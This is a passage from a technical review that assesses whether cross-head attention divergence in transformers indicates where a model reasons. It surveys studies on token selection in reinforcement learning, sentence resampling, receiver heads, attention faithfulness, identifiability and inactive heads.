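Another problem is that training on whole answers tests only the average score over an answer's tokens. In an answer of ten tokens, a score of 0.2 at every token has the same average as a score of 2 at one token and 0 at the other nine. The regression would give the same prediction whether the 2 fell on a wrong name or on a comma. Researchers could easily highlight the tokens with the most suspicious scores, because a logistic regression only multiplies and adds before it converts the result to a probability, so its score for an answer is the average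 of the scores it would give to the separate tokens. Van Dijk proposes flagging unreliable parts of an answer in a similar way. But to find out whether high scores pick out the errors, researchers would need labels for individual tokens, as Li and colleagues had for objects in images. They would also have to fix the direction and threshold of the score in advance and then apply them to new texts.

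## Do the scores pick out the tokens that matter for reasoning?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether cross-head divergence is higher at the tokens or sentences that matter most in a chain of reasoning. The closest studies use other attention measures, and they define "matter" differently from one another. A token may matter because training on it improves the model, because replacing it changes the answer, or because later tokens attend to it. A score that picks out the important tokens under one of these definitions might not do so under another.

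### Training on the highest and lowest scores

In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues ranked tokens by attention entropy after averaging the heads, and tested the ranking with reinforcement learning. Here, a model writes several solutions to each mathematics problem and software checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely and those of incorrect solutions less likely. Normally, every token in a solution gets the same credit or blame. Li, Wu and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B-Base on either the fifth of tokens in each solution with the lowest attention entropy or the fifth with the highest.

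They also trained on a random fifth of the tokens, which was a strong baseline. In a smaller pilot, it reached 42.60 per cent accuracy, against 43.55 for training on every token. Most tokens are therefore redundant for training, and a ranking is only impressive if it beats random selection.

In the full comparison, neither end of the ranking did:

| Tokens used for training | AIME | Average of three other benchmarks | Average of all four |
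|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 | 43.9 | 34.4 |
| Random fifth | 8.1 | 42.2 | 33.7 |
| Lowest attention entropy | 5.6 | 40.4 | 31.7 |
| Highest attention entropy, all 8 runs | 4.6 | 27.9 | 22.1 |
| Highest attention entropy, 3 surviving runs | 12.3 | 43.6 | 35.8 |

Training on the lowest-scoring fifth of tokens was stable but ended with worse results than training on a random fifth. Training on the highest-scoring fifth collapsed in 5 of 8 runs, for example because the solutions shrank to almost nothing.

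The three surviving runs did well on AIME, the hardest of the benchmarks. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 6.5 points means solving about two more problems. On the other benchmarks, these runs did about as well as the model trained on every token. The paper's text gives their average there as 46.1, which doesn't match the scores in its table. The average AIME score for all eight runs was only 4.6, so the five that collapsed must have scored close to zero. Li, Wu and colleagues treat the surviving runs as a hint that high-entropy tokens carry a useful signal for hard problems, not as proof that training on them works.

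The collapses don't seem to come from the size of the updates. Training on a fifth of the tokens can make each one count five times as much as usual, so Li, Wu and colleagues also tried a version without this increase. In that version, the model learned too little from the high-entropy tokens. Training on the low-entropy tokens was stable in both versions.

### Position and output entropy

Attention entropy seems to be more than a stand-in for position, because training on a fixed part of each solution didn't produce the same pattern. A model trained on only the first fifth of each solution learned almost nothing. One trained on only the last fifth learned more, but still did much worse than the model trained on every token.

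These controls rule out the simplest explanation, but token position could still account for part of the pattern. A better control would use random tokens with the same spread of positions as the high-entropy ones. Li, Wu and colleagues list such a control among their methods but give no results for it.

They also checked whether attention entropy measures the same thing as output entropy. Across 97,995 tokens, their correlation was −0.19, so each accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the other. The negative sign counts against reading spread-out attention as uncertainty, which would predict a clearly positive correlation. Training on the fifth of tokens with the highest output entropy also gave different results from selecting tokens by attention entropy. It matched full training on average, at 34.35, but scored only 1.8 on AIME.

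"Wait", "Maybe" and "First" were common among tokens with high output entropy but low attention entropy. Attention entropy was high for predictable words such as "divide" and "minus", and for pieces of formula markup such as "frac" and "begin". These examples come from a word cloud, not a statistical test. Still, "Wait" is the word people most often cite as a sign that a model is reconsidering, and this score places it in the lower half.

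### Changing the weights of all the tokens

Li, Wu and colleagues then kept every token and changed only its weight. At first, tokens with low attention entropy had the largest weights. Over 80 training steps, the weights shifted until tokens with high entropy had the largest. This raised average accuracy from 34.39 per cent to 37.40 per cent when the entropy came from layer 8, 37.15 per cent when it came from layer 20, and 37.35 per cent when it came from layer 31.

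The gain looks real. With layer 20, each of three runs beat each of the three ordinary runs, and the method added more than 3.5 points on two other Qwen models. It is less clear that the gain depends on which tokens get the larger weights:

| Weights (entropy from layer 20) | AIME | Average of three other benchmarks | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all tokens | 5.83 | 43.91 | 34.39 |
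| Always favour low entropy | 5.78 | 43.74 | 34.25 |
| Always favour high entropy | 5.59 | 45.82 | 35.76 |
| Low first, then high | 9.75 | 46.28 | 37.15 |
| High first, then low | 3.78 | 47.87 | 36.85 |

Reversing the order kept almost all of the average gain. The remaining difference of 0.3 points is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the same method (0.77). The original order did better on AIME, and the reverse order did better on everything else.

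Both schedules also change the overall size of the updates. Halfway through the 80 steps, for instance, every token has a weight of 0.5, whatever its entropy. Shuffling the same weights among the tokens would show how much of the gain comes from entropy and how much from varying the weights at all, but Li, Wu and colleagues don't report this control.

### Why useful training tokens need not be where the reasoning happens

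Suppose entropy does identify tokens that are useful for training. That still wouldn't show that the model reasons at those tokens.

In reinforcement learning of this kind, the update to the chosen token's output score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. If a model works out that a sum is 19 and gives "19" a probability of 0.99, the update is 0.01 times the credit for the solution. If it writes "Wait" with a probability of 0.3, the update is 0.7 times the credit, or 70 times as large. The model may have done far more computation to produce "19", but the update is small because the model was already nearly certain of that token.

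The study's results fit this. Training on the 20% of tokens with the lowest output entropy left accuracy close to zero. Those tokens could include the results of many calculations, but the model was already almost certain of which tokens to output.

Li, Wu and colleagues say that attention entropy is not a standalone measure of a token's importance. It also can't isolate disagreement between heads, because it is computed after averaging their attention and so combines the heads' average entropy with the divergence between them. Repeating the training with tokens ranked by each component separately would show which, if either, leads to the collapses.

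### Sentences that change the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured importance more directly. They took 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences, that the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had written to 10 difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model could replace it. They ignored replacements with a similar meaning and measured how much the distribution of final answers differed between the two sets.

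In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It started towards the wrong answer, 20, by counting four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal digits. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Continuations that included this sentence were much more likely to be correct.

An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had chosen the right approach but hadn't carried it out at that point. Across the dataset, the older method gave the highest importance to sentences in which the model calculates, while resampling gave it to sentences in which the model plans or reconsiders. Both results make sense, since the plan determines which calculation the model does and the calculation produces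 the number. But a claim that a score marks "the important step" needs to specify the kind of importance.

#### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for important sentences using attention alone. For each head, they calculated how much attention every sentence received from later ones, leaving out nearby sentences. They then measured the kurtosis of these values, which is high when a few are far more extreme than the rest. Heads with high kurtosis, which they call receiver heads, give a few sentences much more attention than the others.

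Which heads are receiver heads is somewhat stable across problems. When Bogdan and colleagues split the problems into two halves, the correlation between the heads' kurtosis in each half was 0.67. The receiver heads gave the most attention to sentences used for planning, reconsidering or checking, and little to sentences used for calculation, which broadly matches the resampling results.

The match was much weaker for single sentences. The average rank correlation between attention from receiver heads and importance under resampling was 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues also tested masking by blocking all attention to a sentence and measuring how the predictions for later sentences changed. The correlation between receiver-head attention and the effect of masking was 0.19.

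These correlations are consistent but low. With resampling, 18 of the 20 solutions had a positive correlation, so the relationship is unlikely to be chance, but it would be a poor guide to which sentence mattered in a particular solution. The results of resampling and masking were also only weakly correlated with each other, at 0.20 over pairs of sentences and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Resampling is noisy even with 100 continuations, and masking creates a situation that never occurred in training. The correlations may therefore be low partly because these measures of importance are imperfect.

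A sentence's position in the solution also affects how much attention it receives. Later sentences share attention with more sentences, but they are also closer to the sentences that attend to them. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that position had produced their results, but their only correction for it was to leave out nearby sentences.

#### What receiver heads imply for divergence

Receiver-head scores measure how much attention a sentence gets from later tokens, whereas cross-head divergence measures how much the heads at a token differ in where they attend. Suppose all the heads at later tokens attend to the sentence with the plan. That sentence gets a very high receiver-head score and the divergence at the later tokens is zero, but we can't infer from this what the divergence is at the plan's own tokens.

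If anything, these results suggest that agreement between heads, rather than divergence, is a sign of reasoning. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Bogdan and colleagues take this convergence as evidence that the sentences are important. However, the correlations use each head's average attention from all later sentences, so the heads could still diverge at particular tokens.

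Receiver heads may not be specific to reasoning models either. The Qwen reasoning model's receiver heads gave the most-attended sentences 1.8 times as much attention as its base model's receiver heads did, but the same comparison with a Llama model showed no difference.

### The same question in legal reasoning

In 2026, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz repeated parts of this work on invented criminal cases in a five-day project for a training programme. They asked models to reason about the evidence and reach a verdict, and focused on 18 cases where the verdict varied between attempts.

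The sentences that most affected the verdict mostly recalled facts, whereas in mathematics they were mostly plans and reconsiderations. A score tuned to find planning sentences might therefore miss what matters in a legal argument.

Attention was again a weak guide to a sentence's importance under resampling. The correlation was 0.23, and most of the important sentences received less attention than average. Recent sentences got the most attention whether they mattered or not. JeaniceK and colleagues averaged attention without selecting receiver heads, so recency could influence the results more. They also ran only five cases with 10 continuations, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

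JeaniceK and colleagues found nearly the same value as Bogdan and colleagues, 0.23 compared with 0.22. Bogdan's group emphasised that the relationship was consistent and JeaniceK's group emphasised that it was weak, and both descriptions are accurate.

JeaniceK and colleagues also found a problem with measuring a sentence's importance by deleting it and checking how well the model predicts later ones. In one case, deleting the third sentence strongly affected the nineteenth. But both sentences began with "The prosecution says" and mentioned the threshold for drug possession, so the deletion may have mattered because it removed text that phrase-copying heads relied on, rather than a step in the argument.

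### Tokens that later tokens attend to

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied single tokens in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*. They sorted the heads of Qwen3-4B-Base by how far back they attend on average. They calculated each token's attention distance from the 30 per cent of heads with the shortest reach, counting anything more than 10 positions back as 10. They calculated each token's future influence, the average attention it gets from tokens 10 to 50 positions later, from the 30 per cent with the longest.

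They describe a rhythm in which the model attends further back to start a new phrase, then writes a token that later tokens keep attending to. Peaks in influence fell on or just after peaks in distance 53 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent when they shuffled the positions of the peaks. So the rhythm exists, but almost half of the peaks in influence don't follow it.

Li, Dong and colleagues tested whether influential tokens matter by replacing single tokens with other likely ones and letting the model continue. The new continuation shared fewer content words with the original when the replaced token had high influence (an average overlap of 0.53) than when it had low influence (0.63). Overlap was lower for the high-influence token in 87 per cent of trials.

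This intervention is better evidence than a correlation. But the overlap measure is biased towards tokens that the text later repeats. If a solution mentions a price of 18 dollars six times, changing the first 18 to 20 may change all the later mentions and everything calculated from them, even if the method stays the same. Comparing tokens of the same type with similar output entropy would make the test fairer.

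The study also found that output entropy averaged 0.36 at peaks in attention distance, against 0.24 at random positions. Uncertainty was therefore higher where attention reached further back, whereas in the study by Li, Wu and colleagues it was slightly lower where attention was more spread out. These findings are compatible because distance and spread are different measures, but together they make it unlikely that unusual attention is a general sign of uncertainty.

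Neither measure detects disagreement between heads. If one head attends to the current token and another attends 10 positions back, their average distance is 5, the same as for two heads that both attend 5 positions back.

Li, Dong and colleagues then used their measures in reinforcement learning, giving selected tokens in successful solutions 1.5 times the usual credit. Unlike the reweighting experiment described earlier, theirs included randomly selected tokens for comparison. With Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 39.4 per cent with ordinary training, 39.6 with extra credit for random tokens and 40.1 with extra credit for tokens with high output entropy. It rose to 42.1 for tokens with high future influence, and to 43.2 when they combined influence with attention distance. The choice of tokens clearly mattered here, but the result is again about training,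 not about where the model does its work.

#### A few heads can do better

*ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines which steps of a solution get attention while the model writes its final answer. Three other language models labelled each step as essential or redundant. In each of two models, the best head gave the essential step more attention than the redundant one in 95 and 96 per cent of pairs. Most heads did no better than chance, and combining more than a few heads barely improved the ranking or made it worse.

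Nie and colleagues also deleted steps before the model wrote its answer. Deleting the 30 per cent with the highest scores from the best head lowered accuracy, while deleting the lowest 30 per cent had little effect. This is partly unsurprising, because a step that states the result is likely to attract attention from the final answer, and deleting it makes a correct answer less likely.

The signal comes from a few specific heads, as it does for the detectors of wrong answers. Cross-head divergence weights all heads equally, so it could easily miss that signal.

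### Heads that attend to the same tokens

The evidence hardest to reconcile with reading divergence as reasoning comes from work on efficiency. In *Less Is More*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce the computation needed for long solutions by letting each new token attend to only a few thousand earlier ones. They plotted the top 4,000 positions for each of the 32 heads in layer 4 of Qwen3-8B, about 20,000 tokens into a solution to an AIME problem. The heads' positions overlapped substantially, and the patterns were similar at other points and on other problems.

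The plots alone don't prove much, because Yang and colleagues give no figure for the overlap, and two heads that each picked 4,000 of 20,000 positions at random would share about 800. Some of the overlap is also recent text, which all the heads tend to favour.

The stronger evidence comes from a test in which the heads had to share one list of positions. The program takes the positions each head scores highest, merges them into a single list, and adds the most recent tokens. All the heads in the following layers can then attend only to the positions on that list. With a list of 2,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 73.8 per cent of AIME problems, compared with 74.5 per cent when every head could attend to all positions. The solutions averaged about 15,000 tokens.

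This weakens the best argument for treating divergence as a sign of work, which was that heads disagree when a token needs information from several places. If all the heads can use one list of positions, the model can solve hard problems without giving each head its own.

But it doesn't show that divergence is low, because heads can share a list of tokens and still weight them very differently. Two heads with weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) use the same two positions, but their divergence is 0.37 nats, more than half the maximum for two heads. Heads that share a list of 2,000 tokens can also have very different weights.

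Yang and colleagues also compared their method with TidalDecode, in which each head keeps its own list, and which solved only 53.3 per cent of the problems with 2,000 tokens per list. This is weak evidence that sharing a list helps reasoning, because both methods choose positions in one layer and reuse them in later layers. With TidalDecode, one head's list therefore goes to an unrelated head in the next layer, a problem that a merged list avoids. When every layer made its own selection, selecting tokens separately for each head looked competitive, at least in how much of the original attention it retained.

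Sharing also isn't specific to reasoning. Llama 3 8B, which isn't a reasoning model, found a fact hidden in a 10,000-token text every time with a shared list of only 32 tokens. So the results don't justify treating agreement between heads as a sign of reasoning, either.

### Testing divergence directly

Bogdan and colleagues' 20 solutions contain almost 2,900 sentences, and the effect of many of these on the final answer has already been measured. A researcher could calculate cross-head divergence at every token, average it over each sentence, and check whether it predicts that effect within each solution. They would need to control for position and output entropy, and decide in advance whether high or low divergence should mark the important sentences.

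A positive result would support the claim that divergence scores predict which tokens matter, but not yet the claim that they show where the model does its work. Resampling replaces the words of a sentence, so it measures how much those words affect what follows. A short plan can change the whole solution even if the model did little work to produce it. To test whether more of the work happens at tokens with high divergence, a researcher would have to keep the words the same and disturb what the heads do at those tokens.

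## Do attention weights show what a head contributes?

If we use divergence between heads to locate where a transformer does its work, we assume that a head's attention weights reflect what it adds to the residual stream, and that single heads are the right units to compare. Researchers have debated the first assumption since 2019, initially for an older type of network.

### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the practice, common at the time, of displaying attention weights as a heat map over a text and treating the highlighted words as the reason for a model's prediction. Most of their models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. The model then averages those vectors, weighted by a single attention distribution, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction,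 such as whether a film review is positive.

If attention weights explain a prediction, other measures of a word's importance should roughly agree with them. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient measure (how much a small change at each word affects the output) was only 0.37. On the task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it was about 0.1.

Jain and Wallace also kept each trained model fixed and searched, text by text, for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new weights often came close to its maximum of 0.69. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both. In predictions about patients with diabetes, however, moving the attention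 did change the output, probably because a few words in the medical record settle the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that attention weights can't vary freely, because a model computes them with parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

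They then ran the stricter test by training new models to copy the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. This worked. On film reviews, one copy had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, and the average divergence between the two models' attention was 0.615.

But the copy's weights were much less informative than the original model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word separately and gave it fixed attention weights. Its F1 score was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights for every word, and 0.700 with the copy's weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered, even though the larger model didn't need it.

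On two news datasets, forcing the attention weights to be uniform lowered F1 by less than 0.01. The model hardly needed attention on these datasets, so finding alternative weights for them proves little.

The two papers' conclusions are closer than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its prediction. Alternative weights don't undermine a plausible explanation, but Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that anyone who wants a faithful one should treat such weights as a warning. The claim that divergence scores show where a transformer does its work requires a faithful explanation.

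### From recurrent models to transformers

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the dispute rested largely on encoder models doing classification. When a classifier outputs a single number, its attention weights can be rearranged in many ways without changing the result. A language model has to produce probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens, so fewer rearrangements should leave its output unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that question answering, the most open-ended task in the original study, was already harder to manipulate by shuffling the weights.

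The likely cause of the problem also applies to transformers. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network was mixing information between words. By the time the model attends to "was", that word's vector may contain information from the whole review, so it can be as useful as the vector for "waste". When they used a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and the gradient measure on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

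Transformers mix information from different words too, because each attention layer adds information from other positions to the residual stream. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that "a", and the later head seemed to respond to the mismatch between the two countries. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08.

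Two heads attending to different words may be picking up the same information if an earlier layer has copied it to both places.

### Large weights on small vectors

A head's output depends on the vectors it adds up as well as on its attention weights. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of each vector after the value and output matrices have transformed it and the attention weight has scaled it, instead of the weight alone. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a separator whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 to a noun whose transformed vector has length 2. The separator contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the noun one of length 0.2, so the noun contributes more than twice as much with a ninth of the weight.

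BERT often gives high attention weights to separators with short vectors, which add little to a head's output. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the weight on a separator and the length of its vector. Their results support Clark and colleagues' suggestion that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing.

The problem is milder for tokens other than punctuation and special markers. The correlation between their weights and vector lengths was only −0.06, and the lengths typically stayed within about 22 per cent of a head's average, so weights are a reasonable first approximation of what these tokens contribute. But rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the weights were almost unrelated to how common a word was. BERT seems to play down common words by shortening their vectors, which can't be seen in the attention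 weights.

Small value vectors can badly distort cross-head divergence. If one head attends almost entirely to the first token and another to a comma, and the value vectors at both positions are close to zero, the divergence is close to 0.69 even though the heads add almost nothing to the residual stream.

Vector length is also an incomplete measure, because vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel out. *Contribution Weights* (2026) uses a measure that also accounts for direction. It predicted the effect of removing tokens better than raw or value-weighted attention in every model and dataset the paper tested.

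### Different weights, same output

Even if every vector had the same length, two very different attention distributions could produce the same output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that this can happen once a text is long enough. A head in BERT outputs a vector of 64 numbers. Its weights over *T* positions contain *T* − 1 free numbers, since they must sum to one. If *T* − 1 is larger than 64, there are more unknowns than equations, so the output doesn't determine the weights.

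The gap is much larger in long texts. A head of width 128 that attends over 1,000 positions has at least 871 independent ways to shift its weights without changing its output. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) derives the same limit and notes that a vector would need about a million numbers to distinguish all possible attention distributions over a million tokens.

A small example shows what this can do to a divergence score. Suppose two heads have a width of two and turn four positions into the same vectors:

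| Position | Vector | Weight in head A | Weight in head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 4 | (2, 2) | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Output | | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

For head A, the first number in the output is 0.49 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 1, and the other numbers are calculated the same way. The cross-head divergence is 0.60 nats, 86 per cent of the maximum for two heads, even though both heads write the same vector.

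Conversely, two heads with identical attention weights have a divergence of zero but can write completely different vectors if their value matrices differ. This case is probably more common, since heads normally have their own value matrices and an exact match like the one in the table would be a coincidence.

#### How much the proof shows

The proof guarantees that alternative weights exist, but not that they are very different from the originals. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) says the basic argument leaves out the restriction that weights can't be negative. Brunner and colleagues deal with this by noting that softmax makes every weight positive, so a sufficiently small shift won't push any of them below zero. But if many weights are tiny, the shift may have to be too small to affect a divergence score.

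The output of a very sharp head is also harder to reproduce with different attention weights. If a head puts all its weight on one position, other weights can give the same output only if that position's vector is a weighted average of the others. In the table, a head that attends only to position 1 writes (2, 0), which no weighted average of the other three vectors can produce.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds a requirement similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's, that the head's own queries and keys must be able to produce the alternative weights. With the keys fixed, a query of 64 numbers can produce only a small part of the possible distributions over hundreds of positions, so the head may be unable to produce many of the alternatives. This matters less for cross-head divergence because each head has its own queries, and often its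 own keys, so heads A and B can have the weights in the table even if neither could produce the other's.

#### Removing the part that has no effect

Brunner and colleagues also proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of a head's weights that has no effect on its output. In BERT, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention in texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the two became less correlated as texts grew longer. The large peak of attention to separators in the middle layers disappeared under effective attention, consistent with Kobayashi and colleagues' findings using vector lengths.

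Effective attention can't simply replace ordinary attention in a divergence score, because some of its weights can be negative and KL divergence takes logarithms of the weights, which must be positive. It is easier to compare the heads' output vectors directly.

### Heads that contribute almost nothing

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attention weights show which heads are idle. It compared 12 scores. Some scores, such as a head's average attention to the first token or its average entropy, use only attention weights. Others use the length of the head's value vectors or of its output before the output projection. Half of the scores also divide by the layer's average, so a head counts as idle only relative to the other heads in its layer.

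The scores picked out different heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each score's threshold so that it labelled about 10 per cent of heads as possibly inactive. One score was based on attention to the first token. Apart from its layer-adjusted version, no other score shared more than 19 per cent of its selected heads with it. Random selection would give an overlap of about 10 per cent.

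Low entropy was one of the scores that overlapped little with first-token attention. Within a given text, a head with low entropy has a high concentration score, so the concentration score is a poor guide even to whether a head attends to the first token, the usual attention sink.

#### Setting the heads to zero

To find out which of these heads were really inactive, the researchers set their outputs to zero while the models answered MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, choosing the heads afresh for every input. Across 14 models, they could zero an average of 12.2 per cent of heads and keep accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. When they chose heads by attention to the first token, they could zero 4.6 per cent.

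That comparison somewhat favours the other 11 scores, because the 12.2 per cent uses whichever of them worked best for each model. A fairer comparison, available for three models, uses a single score: the average length of a head's output relative to its layer. On average, 8.6 per cent of heads could still be zeroed using that score, against 2.6 per cent using attention to the first token.

The size of the advantage depends on the model. In the four OLMo 2 models, attention to the first token identified at most 2.1 per cent of heads as removable, while the best alternative score identified between 8 and 21 per cent. These models often use sinks at other positions. To label 15 per cent of heads as inactive on MMLU, the researchers had to count any OLMo 2 head that gave the first token more than 7.7 per cent of its attention, which is very low for a sink. But in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and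 Qwen2.5 14B, attention to the first token did slightly better than the alternatives.

The task also affected the two kinds of score differently. In one OLMo 2 model, most of the heads classed as inactive by their attention to the first token were in later layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on questions about everyday physics. When heads were classed by the length of their output vectors, the inactive ones were distributed similarly across layers on both tasks.

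These results all come from multiple-choice tests in which the model answers in one step. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues didn't test long solutions, where zeroing the wrong head could disrupt everything the model writes afterwards. They also zeroed each chosen head at every token of an input, so we can't tell from the results which heads were inactive at a particular word.

#### What inactive heads do to divergence

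Cross-head divergence weights all heads equally, including inactive ones. Suppose 28 of a layer's 32 heads attend to the same word, while the other 4 are inactive and each attend to a different punctuation mark. The divergence is 0.55 nats, even though the active heads all have the same attention pattern.

One remedy is to weight each head by the length of its output vector, both when calculating the mean distribution and when averaging the KL divergences. If the four inactive heads had outputs of zero, the divergence in this example would be zero. The adjusted score would still measure only where the active heads attend, not what they output.

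### Behaviours spread over several heads

Correcting the attention weights doesn't help if a single head is the wrong unit to study. A model can split one behaviour across several heads. Researchers use the term "attention superposition" when a layer has more behaviours than heads.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model, made of 100,000 features. Each feature moves one kind of information between tokens, using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same level of error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

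Some loss was inevitable, because the unrestricted version can do everything the restricted one can, but the size of the loss suggests that many behaviours don't fit into single heads. Jermyn and colleagues call the work preliminary and describe this result as a moderate reason to believe in attention superposition. *Progress on Attention* also offers some support for using attention weights, since features that combined where information moves with what moves were easier to interpret than features that ignored attention.

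Estimates of how common this is vary with the method. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) found that about 25 per cent of the attention units it learned were spread over several heads, so most were in a single head.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found much more spreading across heads in a small four-layer model. They split the model's weight matrices into simple parts, chosen so that only a few matter for any given input and the rest can be removed in any combination. In one layer, every part they found in the query and key matrices spanned more than one head. They describe this as weak evidence by itself, so they also studied particular behaviours.

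One layer had a head that looked like a typical previous-token head, with about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, but other heads also attended to that token to a lesser degree. Removing one part of the query matrix sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. The heads seemed to read largely different information from those tokens. A researcher who looked only at attention weights would see several heads attending to the same tokens and might conclude that they were redundant.

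Another behaviour, attending to earlier punctuation and line breaks, involved the same part of the query matrix combined with a different part of the key matrix. Some heads attended to these boundaries a few tokens back, while another attended to ones much further away. These heads would have a high divergence even though they share a mechanism. So a behaviour spread over several heads can raise or lower the divergence, depending on whether the heads attend to the same place.

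*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies heads that all seem to do the same job when their attention is averaged over many sequences, but whose patterns can differ considerably on any one sequence. Their combined effect also isn't simply the sum of their individual effects. A divergence score for a single token could therefore be high because of how the heads divide a shared job.

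#### Why heads still matter

Heads are still not interchangeable. *HydraHead* (2026) compared the outputs of heads within each layer of Qwen3-1.7B. In most layers, the outputs of at least one pair pointed in almost unrelated directions, and the 16 heads of one later layer favoured many different next words. This fits with Bushnaq and colleagues' finding, since heads can share the mechanism that determines where they attend and still move different information.

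A single head can also have several unrelated functions. Luger and colleagues describe one that links the two pieces of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. If this head diverges equally from other heads at a year and at a line break, the same score reflects two different behaviours. Not every head has several unrelated functions, though. Another head at first seemed to specialise in multiple-choice answers but turned out to do something more general.

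*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) measures a head's contribution more directly. It represents the residual stream as a sum of interpretable features. To measure how much a head helps a feature at one token influence a feature at another, it multiplies the head's attention weight by how strongly the head's value and output matrices pass the first feature on to the second. If the head doesn't transmit the relevant information, the product is zero even when the attention weight is large.

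Kamath and colleagues used this to choose heads for an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes a sentence about "Aunt Sally" by repeating the name "Sally". To stop the repetition, they had to alter attention to the name in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that, without the freezing, later heads compensated by attending to the name when the altered heads stopped.

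## What happens when high-scoring heads are changed or removed?

If a high score marks the heads that matter, removing those heads should do more damage than removing others. Nobody appears to have tested this for cross-head divergence. Researchers have tested it for other scores, such as the attention entropy of single heads, the attention a head gives to one position, and an entropy calculated from heads' outputs. Some of the heads identified by these scores are essential, while others can be removed with almost no effect.

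### Equally selective heads in a model for tables

Gupta and colleagues compared attention entropy with the effects of interventions in TabPFN-2.5. This transformer reads a table of examples with known answers, plus a new row, and predicts the new row's answer without further training. They studied the heads that move information between columns, three in each of 18 layers. They used two invented tasks, one where the answer was *a* × *b* + *c* and one where it was the square of the sum of 50 numbers. Their score, each head's normalised attention entropy, runs from 0 (fully concentrated) to 1 (evenly spread).

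In the clearest result, two equally selective heads had very different effects on the prediction. On the multiplication task, Heads 0 and 2 in layer 0, the first layer, both had an entropy of 0.22, as selective as a head that puts about 94 per cent of its weight on one of four positions. Ablating Head 2 changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, roughly five times the effect of any other head, while ablating Head 0 had almost no effect.

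Gupta and colleagues also report a case where entropy and an intervention agree. Head 2 had its lowest entropy, 0.21, at layer 6, which is also where patching it restored the most. They take this as converging evidence that the head performs a targeted operation there. But 0.21 is barely lower than the 0.22 at layer 0, and the match doesn't extend to the other heads or to the second task:

| Task | Head | Layer with lowest entropy | Layer where patching peaks | Layer where ablation peaks |
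|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Multiplication | 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
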